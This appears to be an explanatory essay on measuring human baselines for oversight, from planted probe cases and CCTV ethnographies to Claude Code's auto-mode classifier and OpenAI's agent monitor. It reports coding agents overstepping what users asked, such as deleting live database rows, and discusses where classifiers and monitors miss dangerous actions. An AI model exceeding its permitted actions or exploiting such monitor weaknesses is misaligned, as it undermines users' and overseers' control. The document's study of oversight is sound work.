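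Plants can also help people find more real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among L-like shapes, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. In another round, they mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and circled the T after the student answered. The students found more of the real Ts in that round, with no significant change in false alarms. The extra displays raised the share containing a T from 10% to 25%, and a later experiment suggested that this increase helped more than the feedback did. So feedback after every case can make people more reluctant to report a target by showing them how rare targets are, while plants can make targets seem more common.

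However, the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target the researchers planted. When participants had to look for both Ts and Os, their improvement at finding each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Eye tracking suggested that the planted targets drew people's attention to similar shapes, but didn't make them look at more of the display.

The projected guns and bombs at airports may therefore help screeners find real ones, as Becker and colleagues suggest, but they also change the performance they measure. An airport that stops using them can't assume its old detection rate still holds. A good score on familiar pictures also doesn't guarantee that screeners will notice an unfamiliar weapon. The police force would have the same difficulty. If all its planted searches are for ex-partners, reviewers may get better at spotting those but no better at noticing an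 officer who sells addresses to a private detective.

### Direct observation

An observer watching overseers at work can learn things that a record of decisions leaves out, such as whether a sergeant reads each search or just scrolls past it. But people behave differently when someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect.

Hospitals have measured the size of this effect on hand-washing, because electronic dispensers can keep counting after a human observer leaves. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), by Srigley and colleagues, covers eight months in two units of a university hospital. An electronic system recorded every use of soap and hand rub and tracked the movements of the hospital's hand-hygiene auditors. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers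 out of sight at the same time. The visible dispensers had averaged 1.07 uses an hour in the week before.

The rate was 1.50 in the few minutes before an auditor arrived and rose only afterwards, so it is unlikely that the auditors just happened to visit at busy times. The rate did not change significantly inside patients' rooms. It seems that staff washed their hands more where the auditor could see them, and that the visit did little to remind them to do so elsewhere.

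These figures count uses of a dispenser, so they don't show what share of the necessary hand-washing took place. Measuring that share requires counting the occasions that called for hand-washing, which *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* did in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Human observers recorded that staff cleaned their hands on 56% of these occasions in one phase and 65% in a second. With no observer present, the electronic system recorded 40%. When both worked at the same time in the second phase, the system gave a higher figure than the observers, 71%, so it wasn't simply stricter than they were.

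The size of the Hawthorne effect varies too much to correct for it with a standard deduction. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reviews earlier comparisons of open and hidden observers. Open observers recorded compliance 7 to 16 percentage points higher than hidden ones in studies before 2009, and 30 to 34 points higher in later studies.

An inspector who sits beside the sergeants would mostly learn how well they can work when they try. That helps to estimate the careful-expert baseline, but using it as the typical-practice baseline would understate how much the software improves on normal practice. The inspector would learn even less about misconduct, since a sergeant is unlikely to approve a friend's search without checking it while an inspector is watching. Longer visits may help, and researchers have spent long periods in camera control rooms.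 The force could also collect data electronically, as the hospitals did, for example on how long each search stays on a sergeant's screen. This would cover night shifts as well as inspections, although a sergeant who knew about it could leave a search open without reading it.

### Repeat review of the same case

Many decisions have no answer key, and the best available check is to ask someone else to judge the same case. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in a March 2026 study of AI-written code. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, from three open-source projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) and 47 human-written ones that the projects had previously accepted. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, or that the human-written ones had already passed review.

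The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. An AI patch as good as these would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of rejection. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the rate for the human patches:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{share of AI patches accepted}}{\text{share of human patches accepted again}}$$

A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time gets a corrected score of 34/68, or 50%. METR compared these scores with those from an automated grader, which runs tests and passes all the human patches. The grader's scores were on average 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' raw acceptance rates and 24 points higher than the corrected scores. Without the correction, METR would have overstated the gap by nearly half. Even with the correction, maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI patches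 that passed the automated tests. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

METR acknowledges that it ignored the uncertainty in the 68%. Because that figure comes from only 47 patches, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. For the model with a corrected score of 50%, the true score could then be anywhere from 43% to 63%.

The corrected score compares AI patches with human ones, and it would be a mistake to read it as the share of AI patches that are good enough to accept. That reading assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. If they accept 34% of a model's patches overall, the share that is good is

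$$\frac{34 - 10}{68 - 10} \approx 41\%$$

The 68% reflects more than disagreement among reviewers. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally use and were looking at old problems, both of which could have made them reject more patches. They might also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have made them accept more. Many of the rejections seem to have been about finishing touches, because on average the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to acceptable. The maintainers also saw several attempts at the same problem, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

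Repeat review would show the police force how much agreement it can reasonably expect from software. If a second investigator upholds only 68% of a colleague's flags, it makes no sense to reject software because investigators uphold only 68% of its flags. But two people can agree and both be wrong. If every sergeant ignores searches by senior officers, a second sergeant will confirm the first one's decisions and the force won't discover the mistake. Repeat review works best alongside planted cases, for which the force knows the answer.

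### What to report about a human baseline

In *Position* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines for AI evaluations against a checklist they had developed. They concluded that existing methods, including those behind many claims that a model is "super-human", were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI companies' tests of chemical and biological risks, lists what a company should publish about a human baseline. This includes the number of participants, their qualifications, how the company recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. A company that has no human baseline should explain why. Reports on human overseers should also include their training, pay and time, because these help determine whether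 the result represents typical practice or the work of careful experts.

METR's study shows why such details matter. METR recruited its maintainers by cold email, and people who answer such an email may be more conscientious than those who don't. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, so they had more reason to be careful than someone with a quota of cases to clear. Because METR reported these things, a reader can tell that its maintainers had better incentives than many reviewers do, but worse tools than they would normally have.

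If the police force tests its sergeants against the software, it should publish the same details about both. The sergeants and the software should review the same searches with the same information, or the force should say how their information differed. Software given an officer's whole search history may outperform a sergeant who sees one search at a time, even if the sergeant has better judgement. In that case the force should try showing the sergeants the history before it pays for the software.

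## Human approval and automated checks of coding agents

With Claude Code, a company has measured people and software on the same dangerous actions and then changed who does the job.

A coding agent works in a loop. The language model proposes an action, the program around the model carries it out, and the model reads the result before proposing the next one. A permission prompt pauses the loop between the proposal and the action. In Manual mode, as described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The user reads the proposal and approves or rejects it. The user can also create a standing rule that allows all later commands of the same type without a prompt.

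In auto mode, the classifier decides whether to allow actions instead of the user. File searches and edits inside the project skip it, but it checks nearly everything else, using the user's messages and the actions the agent has proposed. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic doesn't want the agent to persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, which can contain text from untrusted sources. Without this information, when an agent proposes canceling a numbered job, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

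The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about each action the first one blocked before deciding whether to allow it. In March, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, and missed 6.6% of the 52 cases in which an agent had overstepped. With both stages running, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. The second stage therefore prevents about 810 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions, but lets through about another one in ten of the harmful ones.

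### Careful users and typical users

The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" from careful manual approval but gave no miss rate for careful users. The 52 cases couldn't have provided a fair one. Some were included because an employee had refused the action at the time, so they would overstate how well people do, as the police force's records did for the sergeants.

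There was still good reason to expect careful users to do better, because they know what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

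In August, Anthropic compared the classifier with typical users and made it the default. Typical practice is a sensible baseline for choosing a default, since a default applies to everyone who doesn't change it, but it is the wrong baseline for a programmer who reads every command and is wondering whether to stop reviewing them.

For many users, the alternative was almost no oversight. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. As of June, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written standing rules for shell commands, and many of these rules allowed almost anything, such as any Python program.

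### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic's first evidence that typical users are careless is that they approve most permission prompts, 93% according to its March article and 97% according to its August one. Neither figure proves carelessness, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. If 20 actions in 10,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of all actions, only 0.2 percentage points less than someone who approves everything without reading it.

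OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and needs approval for actions outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that can answer these requests in place of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval, and the reviewing agent approved 713 of them, or 99%. Fatigue can't explain this high approval rate, because the reviewing agent doesn't get tired.

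Claude Code's users reject more prompts than the rarity of harm would suggest. At a rejection rate of 3%, they reject 300 of every 10,000 prompts. If only 20 of the 10,000 proposed actions are harmful, at least 280 of the rejections are of harmless ones. Users may have rejected these because they wanted a different approach or changed their minds. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or agents may have become better at proposing what users want.

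The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task, so they don't approve everything they are shown. But the 39% doesn't measure how well they detect danger, because a plan can be unwelcome without being dangerous, and users often reject a plan to get a better one.

Users' own reports are better evidence of carelessness. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 people who work in software about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so low overall attention might still be enough if people focus it on the requests that matter.

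Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily take the same care when approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write. Of these, 61% often approve at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. An organisation that wants a careful-expert baseline therefore can't get one just by recruiting people known for reviewing code well.

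### The August experiment

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it was measuring.

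The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and the tester refused six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both caught 137 commands (143 − 6, or 937 − 800), and neither caught the remaining 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
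|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An organisation that wanted extra safety could require both the classifier and a person to approve each action. According to the table, this would catch 943 commands instead of 937 and cut the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. However, a person would again have to answer every prompt. If 20 actions in 10,000 are harmful, a person would have to answer about 88,000 prompts for each extra harmful action caught.

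The approval click adds so little partly because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused six, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to judge too, or less obviously dangerous.

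Another option is to show people only what the classifier blocks and let them overrule it. If they approved the same commands as the testers did, they would release 800 of the 937 blocked commands, but they might take a rare warning more seriously than a routine prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence from 113 people outside the software industry, each of whom supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked about every action and approved 40% of these seven. Another group was asked only about the ten actions that a model had picked out for review, which included all seven, and approved 46% of the seven. Selecting the prompts didn't make people stricter,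 but the prompts didn't say that a model had found anything suspicious, and a clear warning might work better.

### Doubts about the human figure

Approval fatigue, which Anthropic gives as the reason for auto mode, explains only part of the testers' poor performance. Even early in a session, they caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%, while the classifier's catch rate stayed the same. The testers may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, or may not have recognised the danger.

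The fall to 5% may also partly reflect differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the vendor randomized when the command appeared, the testers who clicked through prompts fastest could be overrepresented among those who had already answered 50.

Each person saw only one planted command, which keeps harm rare, as it is in real work. It is therefore unclear whether everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or whether a seventh of people catch nearly all of them and the rest catch none. In the second case, the careful minority would do better by keeping their approval prompts than by switching to the classifier. A study with several planted commands per person, spread over weeks, could distinguish the two.

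The setting could have biased the result either way. People usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. But the testers had no code of their own to lose, and a person who approves a destructive command in a throwaway workspace might refuse it at work. It is also unclear how closely the testers resemble Claude Code's users. The announcement's text calls them professional testers, while the caption on Anthropic's chart calls them developers.

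The choice of commands probably favoured the classifier. Its main weakness in March was misjudging what the user had agreed to, which a clearly dangerous command unrelated to the task hardly tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier soon after its launch on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate of 81%, partly because more than a third of the actions never reached it. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the August test used. If the vendor repeated a few dozen, the classifier's 937 catches are much weaker evidence than catches of 937 different commands, because it would tend to give the same answer each time a command was repeated.

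Anthropic also published no false alarm rate for the testers, so we can't tell from the experiment alone whether the classifier is better at recognising danger or merely stricter. In Yan's study, the checker that caught more also raised more false alarms. People who had to approve or refuse every action let through 40% of those that went too far and refused about 6% of those the task required. The model that flagged actions for review caught all seven that went too far, but it also flagged three of the 11 required ones (27%).

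For Claude Code, strictness probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Users reject 3% of prompts in ordinary work, so their false alarm rate can't be much above 3%, and the classifier's was 0.4% in March. The classifier therefore seems to catch more dangerous commands while blocking fewer harmless ones. However, these rates come from different actions and months. The vendor could have tested this directly by counting how often the testers refused the ordinary prompts in the same sessions.

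Yan's participants missed 40% and Anthropic's testers missed 86%, but neither figure is a general human miss rate. Problems were easier to notice in Yan's study because more than a third of the prompts went too far, the descriptions were in plain language, and supervising was the participants' only task. Some of the "misses" may also not have been mistakes. For example, one of the seven actions was phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the first group approved it, perhaps because they were glad of the help.

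Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It says that teams and businesses using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. There is no sign that it misreported anything, but a company that commissions its own test can unintentionally choose commands, testers and measures that suit its product. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, has tested the classifier on synthetic harmful actions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Those tests compared two versions of the classifier, without a human baseline. An outside group would add more by repeating the August experiment with its own commands than by running another test of the classifier alone.

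### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose users had allowed it to analyse their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

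These are shares of the flagged sessions and not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose serious harm is equally common in both modes, but the systems flag more auto mode sessions because those run for longer and contain more actions to flag. With invented totals, Anthropic's percentages could look like this:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
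|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.63% | 0.63% |

The bias could also make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is, if the systems flag a smaller share of auto mode sessions. Anthropic could settle this by publishing real numbers for the last row of the table.

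Users also chose which mode to work in. Anthropic was advising them to manually review changes to important live systems, where an agent can do serious harm. Users who followed this advice would have raised the rate for manual approval, however well they reviewed. In many manual sessions, standing rules also let some of the riskiest commands run without a prompt, while auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules. Part of the difference may therefore come from commands that no person saw, so the comparison is between the two settings as people use them, not between human judgement and the classifier's.

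### Oversight before and after the prompt

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that answering approval prompts is only part of how they oversee agents. Much of the oversight happens before or after the agent carries out a task. Developers first set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then plan the work with the agent and break it into small pieces that are easy to test. They rarely watch the agent while it works, but they review the results afterwards. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks, so developers who leave agents running overnight may work differently.

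The interviews help explain why users reject so many plans and so few commands. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they put effort into plans because fixing a design early is easier than changing code later. But several also treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent went on to do, and an agent can depart from a good plan. Developers also take shortcuts when they review the work later, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct. Later review also comes too late if the agent has deleted something with no backup.

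Developers can still set limits, plan and review in auto mode, so the August experiment measured only what the approval click adds to human oversight. Removing the click may also weaken these other forms of oversight. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that individual requests were easy to understand, but that after bypassing permissions it was no longer clear what the agent was doing. However, Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

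Limits set in advance work only if people are willing to make them firm. A third group in Yan's study wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, the rule-writing group blocked only about 40% of excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that had to approve everything, although Yan assigned some of the rule-writers after random assignment had ended. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered, without anyone having to pay attention at the time.

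### Staff approvals and staff reports as a baseline

OpenAI has used its own staff's behaviour to judge Codex's automated reviewer. To check that the reviewer wouldn't get in people's way, Trębacz and colleagues measured how often it approved requests that users had approved, which was about 99% of the time. This is a reasonable test of convenience, but it measures false alarms only if the users were right to approve. If they approve dangerous requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did, some of the reviewer's refusals may be correct. Trębacz and colleagues measured misses on synthetic cases, and the reviewer caught 90% of those in which the agent had gone too far. They give no figure for people on the same cases, so their results don't show whether the reviewer is better or worse than the users it replaces.

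The other human baseline was what OpenAI's employees had reported. In March 2026, the company said that one of its most capable models was monitoring 99.9% of the coding work that agents did internally. Unlike an approval prompt, the monitor reads the record of an agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, and sends the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. It had flagged every problem that employees had independently reported, and others that they hadn't.

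The extra problems show that staff reports were incomplete, so catching everything staff reported is a weak test of a monitor. Employees are most likely to report conspicuous behaviour, which is also the easiest kind for a monitor to catch. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, 30 times conspicuously and 70 times subtly, and staff report ten of the conspicuous cases. A monitor that catches all 30 conspicuous cases and 14 of the subtle ones flags every case that staff reported and 34 more, but it misses the other 56. Planting subtle cases in the agents' records would give OpenAI a better estimate of how many cases the monitor misses than any number of staff reports.

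## What researchers saw in camera control rooms

The studies of coding agents measured whether people notice a dangerous action. They reveal little about how overseers use their power, because a tester with an "approve" button has few ways to abuse it. Operators of closed-circuit television (CCTV) have many more, since they can zoom in on almost anyone in a town centre, follow that person from camera to camera, and decide whether to call the police. Since the 1990s, a few researchers have sat beside operators to see whom they watch and why.

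This method is ethnography, in which a researcher spends weeks or months with a group of people, watching them work, talking with them and keeping detailed field notes. It can uncover conduct that official records omit, because a record usually starts when an operator phones the police, an officer makes an arrest or a member of the public complains. If an operator spends five minutes zoomed in on a woman's body, none of these things happens, because she doesn't know about it and the colleague at the next screen may be looking too. An ethnographer in the room can write down what the operator did and said. A long stay helps because operators find it easier to behave well for an hour than for a month, and because rare events take many hours to observe.

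### Three control rooms in 1995 and 1996

Norris and Armstrong give the fullest figures in *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*. They studied three British control rooms between May 1995 and April 1996 and gave the places false names. Metro City, the commercial centre of a large city, had 32 cameras. County Town, an affluent market town, had more than 100, and Inner City, a busy high street in a poor, ethnically mixed borough, had 16. An observer shadowed one operator on each shift, covering 25 operators and 592 hours in total.

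The observer recorded every "targeted surveillance", meaning that an operator watched a person or group for more than a minute, or that someone outside the system, such as the police, had asked for the surveillance. There were 888, or three every two hours. Norris and Armstrong then sorted them by reason. A case was "crime related" if the operator had any explicit grounds for suspicion. This included a youth crouching beside a car, who was probably tying his shoelaces, and a known shoplifter who was doing nothing unusual. Rowdiness at closing time was "order related", and the scene of a traffic accident was "other". If the target was not a known offender and had done nothing to prompt suspicion, the surveillance was for "no obvious reason". These rules are generous to operators because even poor grounds for suspicion count as a reason.

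Operators watched 30% of targets because of crime, 22% because of disorder and 36% for no obvious reason. The 36% seems to be a share of all 888 surveillances. The observer identified a person in 711 of them, and the breakdown by sex implies that about 45% of those 711 were for no obvious reason. That share was 68% for black people and 35% for white people, and 65% for teenagers and 21% for people over 30.

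Norris and Armstrong also estimate that operators targeted black people 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as their share of the local population would predict. More frequent suspicious behaviour by black people is unlikely to explain this, because surveillance of them had an obvious reason less often than surveillance of other people did. In one case, operators saw two young men, one of them black, exchange a piece of paper and a high-five, and suspected a drug deal. They followed the black man to a clothes shop, where he worked as a sales assistant, and trained a camera on the door in case he ran out with stolen goods.

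Judging whether a reason is obvious is subjective, and the observer may have missed things that operators saw, but this is unlikely to account for the whole racial gap. About 220 of the 711 identified targets were black, and operators watched about 150 of those for no obvious reason. To bring the 68% rate for black targets down to the 35% rate for white targets, the observer would have to have missed a good reason in about half of those 150 cases and in none of the cases with white targets. A more serious weakness is that the 888 surveillances came from only 25 operators, an average of about 36 each. A few prejudiced operators could account for much of the gap, so the typical operator may have been less biased than the average.

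Black people made up about a third of targets but only 9% of those arrested. Norris and Armstrong take this as a sign that the targeting was inefficient as well as unfair, but the numbers are tiny. *UK: CCTV in practice*, a review of their book by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reports that the whole study recorded 45 police deployments and 12 arrests, only one of them of a black person. Even if police had arrested black and white targets at the same rate, there would be about a one in fifteen chance of so few arrests of black people.

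The deployments are better evidence. Black people accounted for about six of them (14%), when their share of targets would predict 14 deployments. Even this gap might come partly from combining three very different places. For example, if most deployments happened in the town with the fewest black residents, the overall share would be low even if operators had treated everyone alike. Arrests are also a poor measure of whether a suspicion was justified. According to Statewatch, the field notes show that some arrests for breach of the peace happened only because the police approached someone.

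### Voyeurism and an assault nobody reported

Norris and Armstrong classed 10% of the targeted surveillance of women as voyeuristic, and found five voyeuristic cases for every protective one. Women were 7% of identified targets, or about 50 people, so these figures come from about five voyeuristic cases and one protective case, in which an operator watched over a woman as she walked to and from a cash machine. With so few cases, the ratio could easily have been two to one or ten to one in another year.

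Five cases in 592 hours is one every 118 hours, or about 74 a year for a single operator's post staffed around the clock. Given chance alone, the true yearly figure could be anywhere from about 24 to 170. These figures exclude looks that lasted less than a minute.

The field notes suggest that voyeurism was routine in at least one of the rooms. Night staff there regularly watched couples having sex in parked cars. An operator said that bored police officers sometimes phoned to ask for the pictures, and staff had compiled a tape for colleagues who had missed them. The capture probability was low despite this evidence because the people who saw the tape treated it as entertainment, and nobody who might have reported the misconduct recognised it as such.

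The operator showed the observer all this on the observer's first night shift, while explaining the job. An observer's presence may do little to discourage conduct that staff consider normal, but is more likely to discourage conduct they know they should hide, such as taking money to pass on pictures. If an ethnographer recorded no bribery, that is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

Most research on CCTV at the time compared crime rates before and after the cameras arrived. Voyeurism doesn't affect recorded crime, so these studies could not have detected it. One of the 12 people arrested was black, so arrest figures alone would also have given an evaluator no reason to suspect that operators were watching black people too much.

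The same studies would also have missed harm that operators saw and ignored. One quiet night, an operator noticed a couple arguing in the street and invited the police staff in the room to watch. The man hit the woman, and she stumbled. By the end six men were watching, booing and cheering, and in 25 minutes none of them sent an officer. Norris and Armstrong note that less serious assaults by men on other men outside nightclubs did lead to arrests. The operator had picked the right scene and could see what was happening, so he would have scored well on a test of spotting assaults in video clips. A miss rate from such a test would be far too low for an overseer who recognises an assault and does nothing.

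### Targets chosen by managers

Some of the biased targeting was policy. When the Inner City system opened, the police officer responsible for setting it up told both shifts that black youths were the priority target and that drug dealing and street robbery were the priority crimes. Operators therefore concentrated on one junction with a row of bus stops, where black teenagers gathered after school. Most of the other cameras covered the general shopping area, and operators hardly monitored them.

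In Metro City, the police liaison officer said that operators were not to use the cameras against traffic offences or vehicle tax evasion, because this would spoil the "feel-good" factor that CCTV was meant to give shoppers. Another town's written code also ruled out enforcing minor traffic law. Norris and Armstrong argue that such exclusions protect older and better-off offenders. People over 30 were about half of the population but only 15% of targets, though a traffic exclusion could explain only part of that gap. Someone other than the operator made both the choice to ignore minor traffic offences and the choice to single out a racial group, though only the first is a defensible use of limited attention.

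The written rules did not match what researchers saw. One northern city's code promised no "deliberate monitoring of people going about their daily business". Another system forbade guards to track people unless they were acting suspiciously. But neither codes of conduct nor training explained what counted as suspicious, though operators had to decide this more often than anything else.

A human baseline built from such rules would be too high, because it would describe operators who watch only people who behave suspiciously. It would also obscure who was responsible when practice fell short of the rules. An operator working under the northern city's code who followed the Inner City officer's instructions would be obeying a superior but breaking the code.

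The cause of unjustified surveillance affects how much of it software can prevent. Suppose operators carry out 100 unjustified surveillances a month, 60 because a manager named the target group and 40 because of their own prejudices. Software with the same instructions but no prejudices would still carry out the 60. It would prevent only 40, so a vendor who claimed it would prevent all 100 would be overstating its benefit by a factor of 2.5. The 60 would stop if the manager changed the instructions, with or without the software.

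Management policy can also distort a miss rate. If an evaluator counts only the offences that managers told operators to look for, and tax evasion isn't one of them, then ignoring a tax evader doesn't count as a miss. Evaluators should therefore find out which offences managers excluded and report them with the miss rate.

### Studies since then

*Life through a Lens* (Smith, 2016) draws on about 320 hours of fieldwork in several British control rooms between 2005 and 2007. One operator pointed a camera at a television in a pub and watched football for 25 minutes. Others took turns zooming in on a roof and guessing which building it was. One used the cameras to direct his wife to an empty parking space and said he could keep an eye on her car.

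Smith interprets much of this as a way of coping. Operators had watched suicides and beatings on screen, unable to do anything until help arrived, and some looked at sunrises or a field of cows for relief. Coping is a less convincing explanation for the parking space, and one operator told him that fights had become a source of entertainment. Still, Smith's interpretation suggests that working conditions cause some of the lapses. Statewatch reports that operators in the three rooms Norris and Armstrong studied earned between £2.60 and £4.60 an hour and worked 42 to 60 hours a week. A typical-practice baseline should include lapses like the 25 minutes of football. An organisation that could afford shorter shifts and better pay should also estimate how its operators would perform with them before it concludes that only software can reduce inattention.

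Ethnographers have found skill in control rooms as well. In *Surveying the Scene*, Luff and Heath (1999) watched London Underground staff and found that they actively survey stations instead of waiting for something to appear on a screen. A baseline that counts only the lapses observers recorded would be as unfair to operators as one based on the rulebook would be to the software.

Operators also influence one another's judgments. Heebels and van Aalst (2020), in *Surveillance in Practice*, combined observation and interviews in Rotterdam's public CCTV control room. Operators and supervisors interpreted scenes together, retelling and joking about what they saw. The humour helped them manage their emotions and talk across ranks, but it also influenced whom they judged suspicious by appearance. Two operators in such a room therefore do not judge independently. If one jokes about a man's clothes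 and both then decide to follow him, their agreement is little evidence that he deserved it. A laboratory test of operators working alone would miss this influence, whether it makes their judgments better or worse.

Piza and Moton (2023), in *Proactive monitoring and operator discretion*, studied police CCTV operations in Newark, New Jersey, using a more structured method called systematic social observation. Observers record the same facts about every event so that researchers can analyse them statistically. The study examined how long operators watched a target and whether they reported incidents that gave the police legal grounds to respond. The reporting data come close to giving a real miss rate because, unlike arrest records, they include incidents that operators should have reported but didn't. But the observers could count only what appeared on the screens while they were looking.

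Several factors influenced these decisions, including whether the operator recognised the target as an earlier suspect, whether the camera covered a commercial area, and whether something blocked the view. The operator's rank and gender also mattered, so a baseline measured on one shift may not apply to another with different staff.

The Newark observations don't represent ordinary practice either, because they come from an experiment described in *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* (Piza, Caplan and colleagues, 2014). The experiment added an operator to watch particular cameras and gave that operator two patrol cars that did nothing but respond. It was meant to overcome two common problems: operators have too many cameras to watch, and police dispatchers give CCTV reports low priority. The results are therefore closer to a baseline for human overseers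 after these problems have been addressed. The observations are also older than the 2023 date suggests, since the experiment's results were published in 2014.

Martín Javier Urtasun's chapter in *States of Surveillance* (2025), edited by Avis, Marciniak and Sapignoli, describes a newer system. Between 2017 and 2019 he observed the control room in Ensenada, an Argentine city with about 60,000 people and 200 cameras. The system recorded every camera movement, so supervisors could check on operators. Operators still filmed their own houses and cars, followed friends and relatives down the street, and watched strangers for voyeuristic pleasure. They also routinely targeted young men from poor neighbourhoods who were doing nothing in particular.

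The movement records could show which way a camera had pointed, but a supervisor would have to recognise the operator's house or cousin to see the misuse. Many operators were political activists who supported a human rights agenda. They sometimes accused the police officers in the room of discriminating against poor youths, but they watched those youths too. Urtasun's study shows that private use and biased targeting continued after newer equipment arrived. It doesn't show whether they became rarer, because he didn't publish counts like those from the 1990s.

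### Using these studies for a present-day baseline

The old rates are a poor guide to current practice. *Behind the Camera* (Baillie, 2019), a master's dissertation on a council control room in northern England, found that researchers had done most studies of this kind between 1990 and 2005. The room started with 69 analogue cameras covering two towns. By 2019 it had 128 mostly digital cameras covering five towns, and two of the cameras detected movement automatically. Sharper pictures could help operators recognise innocent behaviour, but they also make it easier to ogle people. We have no reason to expect the 36% or the 10% to have stayed the same, and we can't tell from the old figures whether they have risen or fallen.

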